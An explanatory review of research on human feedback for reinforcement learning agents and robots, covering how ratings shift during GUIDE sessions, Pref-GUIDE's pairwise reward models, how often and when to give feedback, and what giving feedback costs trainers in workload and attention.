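*GUIDE* says that hovering is more natural than clicking and that searching for the right button can distract people. It cites an earlier experiment on ways of interacting with a screen but reports no workload measure of its own, such as the NASA-TLX. Ji and Chen, who worked with the recorded ratings, do not report one either. CREW can record eye movements, pupil size, brain activity and heart signals, so later studies could look for signs of strain without interrupting the trainer.

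Hovering could easily be more tiring than pressing buttons, because a trainer with a pointer is always giving a rating and has to keep it up to date, while a trainer with buttons can rest when there is nothing to say. GUIDE justifies its imitation network with the same concern, describing human guidance as time-consuming and cognitively demanding.

### The same behaviour with different ratings

*Pref-GUIDE* examines how to use the ratings after the trainer has left. Ji and Chen first checked whether similar behaviour had received similar ratings. They used a neural network called DINO to turn short image sequences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sequences that looked alike. They then used a second program, t-SNE, to plot each sequence as a point on a flat map, and coloured the points by rating.

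If the ratings depended only on what the agent was doing, neighbouring points should have had similar colours. For most of the 50 trainers, the colours did not clearly match. The mismatch was less obvious in Bowling, where the scene changes little.

They also looked more closely at one trainer. In each game, they picked eight moments and, for each, found the most similar moment at least 100 steps away. Some pairs looked almost identical but had very different ratings.

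Ji and Chen conclude that trainers' standards shift during a session. Their examples show inconsistent ratings, but if standards shifted, the same behaviour would also earn lower ratings over time. The maps do not show when the ratings were given, so a reader cannot tell a steady decline from random variation.

Some of the pairs may also have been less alike than they looked, because each sequence had only three images, while the trainer had seen the whole attempt. Heading into an empty corner is useful exploration the first time but wastes time the second, even if the last three images are the same.

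### Comparing moments within five seconds

Suppose a trainer gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.2 for standing still early in the session. Later, the trainer expects more and gives −0.1 for exploring and −0.5 for standing still. GUIDE's imitation network has to predict one number for each behaviour. Its best prediction is the average, 0.25 for exploring and −0.15 for standing still, which is wrong by 0.35 every time.

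Comparing ratings from different parts of the session would be misleading too, because the early 0.2 for standing still is higher than the late −0.1 for exploring. Within each period, though, exploring is rated 0.4 higher than standing still. Pref-GUIDE therefore compares only ratings given within five seconds of each other, on the assumption that the trainer's standards hardly change in that time.

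A five-second window contains ten moments, which form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. In each pair, the program marks the moment with the higher rating as preferred, or records a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale's range. On a scale from −1 to 1, 5% of the range is 0.1, so ratings of 0.42 and 0.35 tie, but a moment rated 0.42 is preferred to one rated 0.30.

The window then moves forward by one moment. A ten-minute session with 1,200 ratings gives 10,755 different pairs, although one careless rating can affect up to 18 of them.

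The program fits a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the probability of winning a comparison. If the model predicts rewards r_A and r_B for two moments, the probability that the trainer prefers A is

P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

and the loss for the pair is

−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

Here y is 1 if A had the higher rating, 0 if B did, and 0.5 for a tie. If the predicted rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, P is about 0.62. The loss is then 0.47 if the trainer preferred A, 0.97 if the trainer preferred B, and 0.72 for a tie. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two predicted rewards are equal.

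#### What the comparisons leave out

Turning ratings into pairwise comparisons discards the size of each difference, so a gap of 0.12 counts as much as a gap of 1.2. GUIDE uses a continuous scale to capture small distinctions, but Pref-GUIDE reduces each comparison to better, worse or equal. The continuous scale is still useful, because if trainers had only three levels to choose from, most ratings given within five seconds of each other would tie.

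The general level of the ratings is also lost. Adding 2 to every predicted reward leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. It would still affect the agent, because a reward of more than 1 per step would outweigh the time penalty and make wandering worthwhile. Ji and Chen do not explain how they set the level. A network's predictions usually start near zero, which may be enough to prevent this problem in practice.

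Short windows also make the comparisons sensitive to the assumed delay. Suppose an agent moves the wrong way for five steps and the right way for the next five, and the trainer takes two seconds to respond. GUIDE shifts the ratings by only one second, which leaves them two steps late, so the program labels the first seven steps bad and the last three good. It then mislabels 16 of the 45 pairs, treating ten real differences as ties and marking a difference in six pairs that have none.

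### What the comparisons added

Ji and Chen continued training the 50 trainers' agents without human feedback for another 50 minutes, or 15 in Bowling. GUIDE's imitation network guided one set of agents, and a reward model fitted to the pairs guided the other. This comparison is better controlled than the one between the pointer and the buttons, because both sets used the same learner and the same original ratings.

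With feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on the tests, Pref-GUIDE did better than GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen attribute this to unreliable ratings from some trainers. Comparing nearby moments can correct for a trainer's slowly changing standards, but not for careless mouse movements.

Pref-GUIDE also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using only the top 15 trainers. Performance dropped when the program compared moments from the whole session, and when it treated every tiny difference in feedback as a preference.

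The first result is probably better evidence of changing standards than the coloured maps, but differences between mazes could also explain it. An attempt at Find Treasure lasts up to 15 seconds, so two moments within five seconds of each other usually come from the same maze, with the treasure in the same place. Comparisons across the session mix easy mazes with hard ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing moments from different attempts made within about a minute of each other.

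#### Fifty reward models vote

To reduce the effect of unreliable trainers, Ji and Chen combine the predictions of the 50 reward models by voting. For each pair of moments, A and B, a model's vote is 1 if it predicts a higher reward for A, 0 if it predicts a higher reward for B, and 0.5 if the two predictions are close. The average vote becomes the pair's new label. If 30 models predict a higher reward for A, 10 predict a higher reward for B and 10 predict close rewards, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. The program then trains a final reward model on these labels.

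Voting gave the best results in all three games, both with the top 15 trainers and with all 50. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, it also beat an expert-written reward that gave the agent points for exploring and for getting closer to the target once it was visible. GUIDE had treated this reward as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve, but it was evidently too low.

However, voting used far more human effort. GUIDE's imitation network learned from ten minutes of one person's feedback, while voting used more than eight hours of feedback from 50 people per game, except in Bowling. A fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled data. This model did better than voting in Bowling but worse in the other two games, where Ji and Chen think trainers' conflicting ratings of similar behaviour interfered with its training. Counting only which side had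 the majority, and not its size, also worked less well than using the average vote.

The votes also cast some doubt on how much the cognitive tests reveal about a trainer. Ji and Chen counted the winning votes from each group.

| Group | Share of trainers | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
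| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 29.0% |

The low scorers' models agreed with the majority almost as often as the top group's models did. If low scorers had given much noisier feedback, their models should have agreed less often. Ji and Chen take the table as a sign that no group dominated the vote, and suggest that averaging dilutes the noise from weaker trainers. Averaging may dilute noise from particular individuals, but the table gives little reason to think that the tests identify those people.

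### Noise, or higher expectations?

The changing ratings that Ji and Chen describe as inconsistent and noisy may reflect good teaching. A good teacher might praise an agent for exploring in the first minute and criticise it for the same thing in the ninth. In the virtual dog experiment behind COACH, people's ratings depended on what the agent had done before.

A similar disagreement arises with ratings of recorded clips. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, people often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores on the task's own reward. The paper presents this as a strength of human feedback, because people may care about things the score leaves out.

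The reason a trainer's feedback changes matters when a model is built to imitate that trainer. If the changes are random, a model that averages them out improves on the person's feedback. If they reflect rising expectations, the average represents a standard that the trainer no longer applied by the end of the session. An agent that trained for another 50 minutes with that model would keep receiving positive feedback for behaviour that the real trainer had begun to criticise.

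Pref-GUIDE is a reasonable choice in either case because it uses the order of the ratings and ignores their level. In the earlier dog example, the detour's advantage falls as the dog improves but always stays 3 points above the advantage of crossing the green squares, so comparisons made at any stage would rank the two routes correctly. This reasoning is exact only for actions in the same situation, and an agent can move through ten different situations in five seconds.

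The GUIDE recordings could help settle the question, since the 50 agents improved at different speeds. Rising expectations should lower the ratings for a given behaviour most where the agent improved fastest. Tiredness should change ratings at about the same rate for everyone, and random noise should not shift them in any consistent direction. Ji and Chen do not report such an analysis.

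## Robot experiments on how often, and at what stage, to ask for feedback

GUIDE recorded a rating at every step, but an agent may learn better from less feedback. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) tested how often to check a robot arm's moves as it learns. The best frequency depended on the arm and changed during training. On three of the five arms, agents that had almost every move checked were at first worse than agents that got no feedback.

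### Five arms and eleven frequencies

The arms were simulations of two real robots, the small humanoid NAO and an industrial arm made by KUKA. The NAO arm used two or four joints, and the KUKA arm used two, four or seven. The agent received its joint angles and the position of a target, and had to bring the end of the arm to the target by turning each joint up to 18 degrees per step. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target zone and 0 otherwise.

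A program acted as the trainer. After each move, the agent asked it for feedback with a fixed probability, the "ask likelihood". If the move had taken the arm further from the target, the program reported a mistake, and the agent undid the move and tried another. The report affected only which moves the agent tried and did not count as a reward.

Harnack and colleagues used ask likelihoods from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.99. They avoided 1 because an arm sometimes has to move away from a target to reach it, and an agent that had to undo every such move could get stuck. They trained 20 agents for each combination of arm and likelihood, then tested them on new targets without feedback or undoing.

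The table shows the change in the percentage of targets missed, compared with agents that never asked. A minus sign means fewer misses. "Early" is the point at which the fastest group's failure rate first fell to a threshold set between 5% and 50%, depending on the arm.

| Arm | Best ask likelihood early on | Its effect early on | Effect of 0.99 early on | Effect of 0.99 on the best result reached |
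|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | 0.5 | −9.9 | −6.2 | −4.2 |
| NAO, 4 joints | 0.9 | −48.4 | −40.4 | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | 0.2 | −5.9 | +7.4 | −3.7 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | 0.6 | −28.6 | +22.7 | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | 0.2 | −32.0 | +21.4 | −1.8 |

With the seven-joint arm, the harm from very frequent feedback grew before it disappeared. When the fastest-learning agents had cut their miss rate to 10% of targets, the miss rate of agents with an ask likelihood of 0.99 was 80.7 percentage points higher than that of agents that never asked, so they had learned almost nothing. They later caught up and ended slightly ahead of the agents without feedback, but agents with a likelihood of 0.5 did better than both.

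Harnack and colleagues conclude that no single frequency is best, and they think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Stahlhut and colleagues found that more feedback was better, while Millán-Arias and colleagues recommended a medium amount and warned that too much could delay learning. Both patterns appear in the table, on different arms.

They also tried changing the frequency during training. On the two-joint KUKA arm, they started with no feedback, then raised the ask likelihood to 0.5 after 14 rounds of training and to 0.99 after 18. Performance dipped briefly at the switch, but over training as a whole these agents did better than agents with a fixed likelihood. The researchers chose this schedule after seeing how the fixed likelihoods performed on the same arm, so the result shows that a good schedule exists, but not that a designer could have found it in advance.

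Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to human trainers. The researchers tuned the learning algorithm for agents without feedback, and other settings might have suited frequent feedback better. The agents also received far more feedback than a person could give. Those with the seven-joint arm needed about two million steps to reach their first good result, so even an ask likelihood of 0.2 meant about 400,000 checks, or about 111 hours of work at one check per second.

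### Why too much correction leaves an agent untrained

An agent with an ask likelihood of 0.99 undoes almost every move that takes the arm away from the target, so it gets little practice at recovering from poor positions. Nothing prevents it from reaching such positions during the test.

Harnack and colleagues measured how much easier feedback made each task. They let untrained agents ask for feedback without learning from it, then divided these agents' failure rate by that of untrained agents that never asked. If feedback cuts the failure rate from 90% to 80%, for example, the ratio is 0.89. The best early ask likelihoods had ratios between about 0.78 and 0.95, and those with much lower ratios tended to do harm.

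A designer can calculate this ratio before training, so it is a practical way to choose a starting frequency. But the range comes from only five tasks, and nobody has checked whether it holds for others.

The explanation applies mainly to feedback that reverses or replaces the agent's actions, because a trainer who says "bad" and lets the robot carry on does not shield it from the consequences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) also point out that undoing an action is often impossible outside a simulation, since a robot can't undo breaking an object. They describe a similar problem with advice about what to do, where the learner never finds out about the alternatives if the adviser makes most of the decisions.

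### Early, evenly spread and late advice

A person who can comment on only a small share of an agent's actions has to choose when to comment. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018, a different team from the one behind the button study) compared three schedules in a small Pac-Man game with two food pellets and one ghost. Trainers gave advice mainly at the start, at regular intervals throughout, or mainly towards the end.

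Ten volunteers each completed five training runs. Each run had 30,000 games and took 1 to 1.5 hours, so people could give input on only about 1% of the steps. The program treated each input as a vote for one of the four possible moves and against the other three.

Early advice was far more efficient than either of the other schedules, and Yu and colleagues recommend that people step in as soon as possible. However, their program gave early advice more weight. Human input had its full weight in the first game and lost 1/30,000 of that weight after every game, so advice in the last tenth of training had less than a tenth of the influence it would have had in the first game. This rule must explain some of the disadvantage of late advice.

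The volunteers also trained better agents than a simulated trainer that followed the same early schedule. The simulated trainer had only one strategy for winning. It always recommended that strategy's best move and marked every other move as wrong, including moves that would have won by another route. People accepted several good strategies, and sometimes suggested moving towards the ghost to reach the food sooner. The results of simulated trainers are therefore not always an upper limit on what people can achieve, even though simulated trainers never get tired.

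Moreira and colleagues tested brief early advice on a simulated robot arm that had to sort six objects by colour and shape. The adviser chose the robot's actions for the first 100 steps, which spanned at most the first six of 300 attempts. With advice from one of 11 people, the robot collected 59% more reward over all of training than a robot without advice. With a previously trained program as the adviser, it collected 64% more, which was not significantly different from the result with human advice (p = 0.40).

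The robot without advice took 100 random actions instead, so its memory contained fewer successful moves to learn from. The experiment shows that a little early advice helps a lot in this task, but the researchers did not test giving the same advice later.

These results can be reconciled with the KUKA schedule, which began with no feedback and ended with a great deal. Early feedback did harm when it was nearly constant, but moderate early feedback helped on four of Harnack and colleagues' five arms. In the other two studies, the early advisers soon left the agent to learn alone or commented on very few of its steps, so it still had plenty of chances to make its own mistakes.

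#### Asking when progress stalls

An agent could also time its requests by its own progress. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) built SPARQ, a method in which the agent asks for help when its performance gets worse or has not improved for a set number of steps. After each request, the agent has to wait before asking again. They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube, with a program supplying the right action on request.

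| When the robot asked | Successful attempts | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 0.66 |
| Always | 100% | 1.33 |

SPARQ and random asking both needed half as many feedback requests as constant asking, so the saving on this task came from asking less often, not from choosing the right moments. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think the task was too easy for timing to matter and expect it to make a bigger difference in harder tasks.

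### Moving more slowly when unsure

People can give more feedback on an action if they have more time to respond. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) used this to get feedback where it was most useful. Their agent, a virtual dog learning commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room", took longer over a step when it was unsure which way to go.

The dog learned with SABL, and the program summarised its uncertainty as the entropy of SABL's probabilities for the four possible moves:

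H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Entropy is 0 when one move is certain to be right and highest when all the moves are equally likely. A second formula turned it into the time per step, T, in seconds:

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

A dog that was certain of its next move spent about half a second on it. If it gave one move a 90% chance and another 10%, it took 0.72 seconds. With two equally likely moves it took 1.81 seconds, and with four it took 2 seconds. The time depended only on uncertainty about the next move, so a dog in a corridor could walk quickly even if it was uncertain which room the trainer had in mind.

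The researchers based the limits partly on Hockley's measurements of people's average response times, which ranged from 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. At half a second per step, a typical trainer would therefore respond only after the dog had moved again.

Sixty online workers each trained two dogs in three simulated homes. Some dogs always took half a second per step, some always took two seconds, and the rest adapted their speed. The adaptive dogs needed significantly less time than the slow ones and about the same number of steps. They needed significantly fewer steps than the fast ones, without taking significantly longer. The share of tasks that people taught successfully did not differ significantly between the three kinds of dog.

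People gave feedback on a larger share of the adaptive dog's slow steps than of its fast ones, as the researchers had hoped. One worker said that the slower pace was less stressful and left time to decide. The extra time alone could explain the effect, even if people didn't understand that the dog slowed down when it was unsure. Workers who were told why the speed changed gave more feedback than those who weren't, but the two groups' dogs learned about equally well.

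Of the 52 workers who expressed a preference, 38 preferred a dog with a constant speed to one that changed pace, mainly because they found the constant-speed dog easier to predict or control. Some of the other 14 said the adaptive dog behaved more like a real one and showed them how well it understood the task.

### Experimenting only while someone is watching

Slowing down helps only if the trainer is watching. A home robot learning to put away dishes might keep practising after its owner has left the room, and a failed experiment could break a glass. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) proposed that the robot should try new actions while someone is watching and otherwise keep to actions that person has approved.

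Their method, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), builds on policy shaping, which treats feedback as an opinion on whether an action was right. If Δ is the number of "good" judgements minus the number of "bad" ones, and C is the probability that any one judgement is correct, the probability that the action is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C set to 0.9, one "good" gives a probability of 90%, two give nearly 99%, and one "good" with one "bad" gives 50%. The robot multiplies this probability by another based on the rewards it has received from the task itself, and uses the result to choose its actions.

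AMPS adds two lists for each state, one of actions the trainer has seen and one of actions that have received more praise than criticism. When the trainer is watching, the robot picks an unseen action half the time and an approved one otherwise, but when the trainer is away, it picks only approved actions. If the relevant list is empty, the robot uses ordinary policy shaping, so an unattended robot can still experiment in a situation the trainer has never judged.

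The researchers first tested AMPS in a simulation in which a robot had to push a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off. A simulated trainer judged 90% of the moves in the attempts it watched and none in the others. AMPS earned 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping when the trainer watched 20 of the 100 attempts. The advantage fell to 26% when the trainer watched half of them and to 6% when it watched them all.

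The evidence from people is much weaker. Fourteen participants supervised a real robot arm doing the same task, and the researchers analysed data from ten of them. Each person judged the first ten attempts, sat behind a curtain for five, judged four more and left the last one to the robot. Over these 20 attempts, AMPS did not do significantly better than policy shaping (p = 0.79). When the researchers continued the training in simulation, AMPS earned about 14% more, but this was not significant either (p = 0.085). The researchers had also fixed in advance when each person would watch, so the robot did not have to work this out.

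#### Calling a busy trainer back

In a follow-up study, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), the robot could detect its trainer and call for attention. Participants wore a red jacket so that an overhead camera could recognise them when they stood at the robot's table. The robot asked for feedback only if it had not yet learned an approved action for its current situation and had not asked too recently.

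In simulation, a robot learning to sort cups by colour needed a trainer's attention for an average of 18.7 actions over 100 attempts. A version that asked at regular intervals needed it for 184.7 actions and earned less reward.

Twelve people then split their time between a real robot and a second task, copying out long words by hand. Everyone used three versions of the system, for 12 robot actions each.

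| When people gave feedback | Actions judged | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever they chose | 5.8 | 77 |
| When the robot called, at regular intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| When the robot called, only if it knew no approved action | 3.0 | 136 |

People gave the selective robot 48.5% less feedback than they gave the robot that left the timing to them, and they copied 77.5% more words. A robot that called at regular intervals produced nearly three quarters of that increase in words. Most of the benefit came from people not having to decide when to check on the robot, and a smaller part came from the robot choosing its moments well.

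No version annoyed people significantly more than the others, and the robot learned about equally well with all three. Twelve actions are too few to tell whether it could manage with less feedback over a longer period, especially because the researchers had already trained it for 47 actions before each session.

A robot that asks for help whenever it lacks information may still waste its trainer's time if the trainer can't help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to predict both how well it would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve. The help was a new route for the exploring robot, not a judgement of its behaviour. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged Spot robot while checking the objects it had found.

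Jiang and colleagues trained their robot entirely on simulated missions, partly with simulated helpers based on recordings of 27 people. With real supervisors, it called for help an average of 10.7 times in ten minutes, compared with 17 for a robot that called whenever it had stopped or was making no progress. It also explored 678 square metres instead of 596, and people reported a lower workload. The proportion of calls that led to useful help rose from 47% to 63%. The simulated training therefore carried over to real supervisors, who could be slow to respond or ignore a call.

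## A virtual warehouse study: who chooses the moment, and what feedback costs the trainer

People who supervised a cup-sorting robot got more of their own work done when the robot called them over than when they had to decide for themselves when to check on it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026) examined how well people's judgements reflected what they thought of a robot, which the cup-sorting experiment did not. The feedback people volunteered reflected how safe they had felt near the robot. When a program prompted people, they gave more feedback, but it was almost always positive and had no detectable connection with how safe they had felt.

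### Sorting crates beside a robot

Participants wore a virtual reality headset and worked in a simulated industrial workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates, and they sorted the contents by colour. The robot then carried the sorted crates to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. The session lasted at most 15 minutes.

Participants also had to answer the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" by choosing a thumbs up or a thumbs down in a pop-up window. One group opened the window whenever they liked. For the other group, it appeared at every third crate the robot took to the belt. Afterwards, everyone completed questionnaires about how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

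| | Participant chose when | Program prompted |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 23 | 21 |
| Judgements per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Thumbs up | 78% | 93% |
| Connection with perceived safety | Clear | None detected |

The two group sizes are probably swapped. Judgements come in whole numbers, so an average of 9.22 is possible with 23 people (212 judgements) but not with 21, and an average of 5.24 is possible with 21 people (110 judgements) but not with 23. The swap would not affect the main result.

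Coroiu and colleagues fitted a model that predicts a person's share of thumbs up from how safe that person felt. Each extra unit of perceived safety multiplied the odds of a thumbs up by about 2.9 in the group that chose when to answer and by about 1.07 in the prompted group.

Suppose perceived safety is measured in standard deviations, and a person with average perceived safety gives the group's average share of thumbs up. Among people who chose when to answer, this person would give 78% thumbs up, someone who felt one standard deviation safer would give 91%, and someone who felt one standard deviation less safe would give 55%. In the prompted group, all three would give about 93%.

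Under the model, it is fairly certain that the groups differed, but not by how much. There is a 95% probability that the multiplier is between 1.1 and 6.7 times as large in the first group as in the second (the 95% credible interval).

### Was it the choice of moment?

Coroiu and colleagues conclude that the timing of feedback directly affects its quality, and that better timing makes up for having fewer judgements. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the prompts were poorly timed. Each came at the end of a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the question invited a literal "yes". The robot stopped automatically within a metre of anyone else, so the distance was always technically sufficient.

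Both groups saw the same question, so the wording alone can't explain the difference between them. But the wording and timing together left very little criticism to analyse. With 93% of its feedback thumbs up, the prompted group averaged fewer than one thumbs down per person in the whole session. The experiment shows a weakness of this prompting schedule, but a different one, such as prompting just after the robot had passed close by, might have drawn more criticism.

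The questionnaire also measured perceived safety only once, at the end. The result therefore shows that people who had felt less safe gave a larger share of thumbs down, but not whether they gave them at the right moments. A robot would need correctly timed feedback to learn which of its movements had been too close.

The study's movement records allow a more direct test. For each judgement, the researchers found the highest inverse time-to-collision in the preceding five seconds, a measure of how soon two bodies would collide if they kept moving as they were. A robot that would reach someone in two seconds scores 0.5, and one that would take half a second scores 2.

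Coroiu and colleagues interpret this test as a weak sign that volunteered feedback responds more to danger. The coefficients in their appendix suggest otherwise, if a thumbs up counts as 1, as the reported averages imply. In the prompted group, participants gave slightly fewer thumbs up when the threat to them was greater (a coefficient of −0.114). In the group that volunteered feedback, the coefficient was 0.16 higher, or about +0.05, which is close to zero and has the wrong sign for the researchers' interpretation. The estimates for threats to the other robots did fit that interpretation, but they were extremely uncertain. There is no good evidence here that people who chose when to answer picked the most informative moments.

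The analysis also leaves out four people who gave no feedback. They were almost certainly in the group that could choose when to give it, since a window appeared in front of the others about nine times. Counting them would lower that group's average from 5.24 judgements to about 4.4. A robot that relied on volunteered feedback would have learned nothing from about 15% of its trainers.

Finally, no robot learned from this feedback. Standard navigation software controlled the robot throughout, and the researchers do not report training a policy on the judgements afterwards. It is still unknown whether five volunteered judgements would teach a robot more than nine prompted ones.

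A third group could test whether it matters that trainers choose the moment themselves, or only which moments they choose. The program would prompt each member of this group at the same times that someone in the first group had opened the window. If these answers also reflected perceived safety, a system could get the same benefit by learning when to ask.

### Did the extra feedback cost anything?

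Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in workload or in the time people took to answer, and conclude that prompting produced more data without extra effort. Their intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. The workload difference could be anything from 0.78 in one direction to 0.48 in the other, probably in standard deviations. The time per answer could have been anywhere from 16% shorter to 48% longer when people chose the moment than when they were prompted.

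The prompted group gave 76% more answers, so even if both groups took the same time per answer, the prompted group would have put in more effort, spending 76% more time answering.

The workload questionnaire covered the whole session, and people spent most of that time sorting crates, so one prompt every minute and a half may have been too small a part of the work to change the score. The researchers do not report whether prompted people sorted fewer crates or made more mistakes, although sorting was their main job.

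Few researchers measure the burden of giving feedback. In the same paper, Coroiu and colleagues also searched one database for work on robots and human feedback from 2020 to 2025. They found 199 records and kept the 20 studies that had real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Eight of the 20 counted the judgements people gave, five measured mental workload, and one examined when people gave feedback. Ten had fewer than 25 participants. The date limit excludes most of the early work on TAMER and COACH, so these counts describe recent robot research, not the whole field.

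### Time per judgement and reported workload

A simple judgement can take less than a second. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trainers labelled an agent's moves in the Atari racing game Enduro as good or bad. They gave an average of 2,405 labels in at most 30 minutes, or one every 0.75 seconds. When they also added a visual explanation, they averaged 2,026 labels, or one every 0.89 seconds. By contrast, people who compared two long written answers needed about seven minutes per pair.

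The number of judgements is therefore a poor measure of effort, and even questions of the same form can differ in difficulty. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compared two ways for a robot to pick pairs of trajectories for people to choose between. One method often produced pairs that people could not tell apart. The other took into account how much the person's answer was likely to reveal, and people found its questions significantly easier (p < 0.005).

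Questionnaires measure effort more directly, but a single workload score can hide differences between methods. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied household objects while teaching a robot facts about them, such as who owned a mug. Participants wore smart glasses that showed the robot what they saw. Each person taught the robot in three ways: choosing what to tell it, answering its questions while tidying, and answering its questions afterwards.

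Average workload on the NASA-TLX was almost the same for all three, between 3.01 and 3.13 out of 7. More specific questions revealed clear differences:

| Burden, from 1 to 7 | Person decides | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |

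The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, but the difference in interruption was not (p = 0.096). Eleven people preferred questions during the task, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to initiate feedback themselves.

These people were supplying facts rather than judging behaviour, but the same trade-off could have occurred in the virtual workshop. A prompt saves people from deciding when to speak, but it may interrupt their sorting and make them think back over several deliveries. If these effects roughly cancel out, the overall workload score will show no difference.

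### Evaluating compared with advising

Trainers may also find one kind of feedback easier to give than another. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared evaluation with action advice in mountain car, a task where a car rocks between two hills to gain speed. Ten students judged the car's last action as correct or incorrect, and ten others told it whether to accelerate left or right next. None had experience with machine learning, so the researchers explained the best strategy beforehand.

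Each student had one attempt at training the car and could stop when they got tired or decided the car had learned enough. At every step, they had half a second to press a key, and they could lengthen or shorten this window during the session.

The advisers gave input on more than twice as many steps as the evaluators, and their input was almost twice as accurate. The difference in accuracy was very large compared with the variation between people. The difference in the number of steps was also significant by the usual standard (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps was not (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count the difference in share as significant because they set the threshold at 0.1146, which is also the exact p-value of another of their results.

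Across both groups, people gave feedback on an average of only 9.15 steps, so the evaluators must have averaged about six or fewer. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the time they had spent. The study is therefore weak evidence about how long people will evaluate an agent before they get bored.

It also does not show that people are worse at judging actions than at recommending them. Bignold and colleagues suspect that many key presses came too late and applied to the next step. Late advice is often still right, because the best direction usually stays the same from one step to the next. But a late evaluation applies to the next action, which may differ from the one the person was judging because an untrained car chooses its actions more or less at random.

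A delay of one step could reduce even a perfect evaluator's accuracy to 56%. Suppose that one of the car's three actions (accelerate left, accelerate right, or neither) is right, and that the car picks at random. A judgement that arrives one step late is still correct if the intended action and the next one were both right (1/3 × 1/3) or both wrong (2/3 × 2/3), which adds up to 5/9. Late key presses could therefore explain most of the gap in accuracy. The program did not correct for delay as TAMER does, though such a correction might have helped the evaluators considerably.

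On average, 66% of the evaluations were positive, close to the 70% in Sophie's Kitchen.

### Feedback as a second task

In most experiments, trainers have nothing to do besides training. People who live or work with a robot usually have other things to do, and Coroiu and colleagues recommend treating feedback as a secondary task. The burden on the person then includes whatever they fail to do while answering.

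In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), a robot interrupted people with questions, and they generally found it helpful and only slightly distracting. But the robot was asking about their goals to assist them, so they had a reason to welcome the interruption. Questions that mainly help the robot learn may be less welcome. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had to answer a stream of questions from a learning machine said they would "turn their brain off".

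People's reports of distraction can also differ from its effect on their work. No version of the cup-sorting robot annoyed people significantly more than the others, but they copied far fewer words when they had to choose the moment for feedback themselves, a difference that measuring annoyance alone would have missed.

Heavy demands can also make attention decline faster. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* used a test in which people respond to each item in a stream but hold back when a particular one appears. In the demanding version, people correctly held back 59% of the time in the first block and 50% in the fourth. In the easier version, the figure stayed at about 65%. By analogy, a trainer with a second task might start to miss a robot's mistakes sooner than one who only watches.

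### Fatigue over long sessions

Researchers often cite fatigue as a reason to ask for less feedback, but they usually infer it from trainers giving less feedback over time. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, people trained TAMER agents under four conditions. In all four, feedback became more frequent early in training and then dropped sharply.

A drop in the amount of feedback may reflect the agent's progress rather than the trainer's tiredness, which is why MacGlashan and colleagues ran their virtual dog experiment. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say that the quality of feedback also falls, since people give less positive feedback over time, but rising standards could also explain that change. Fatigue is easier to detect when people judge material that does not change in response to their feedback.

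Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch the hand of a special clock for occasional double jumps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. People in Mackworth's experiments detected fewer jumps after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or information about their performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging them to pay attention did not help.

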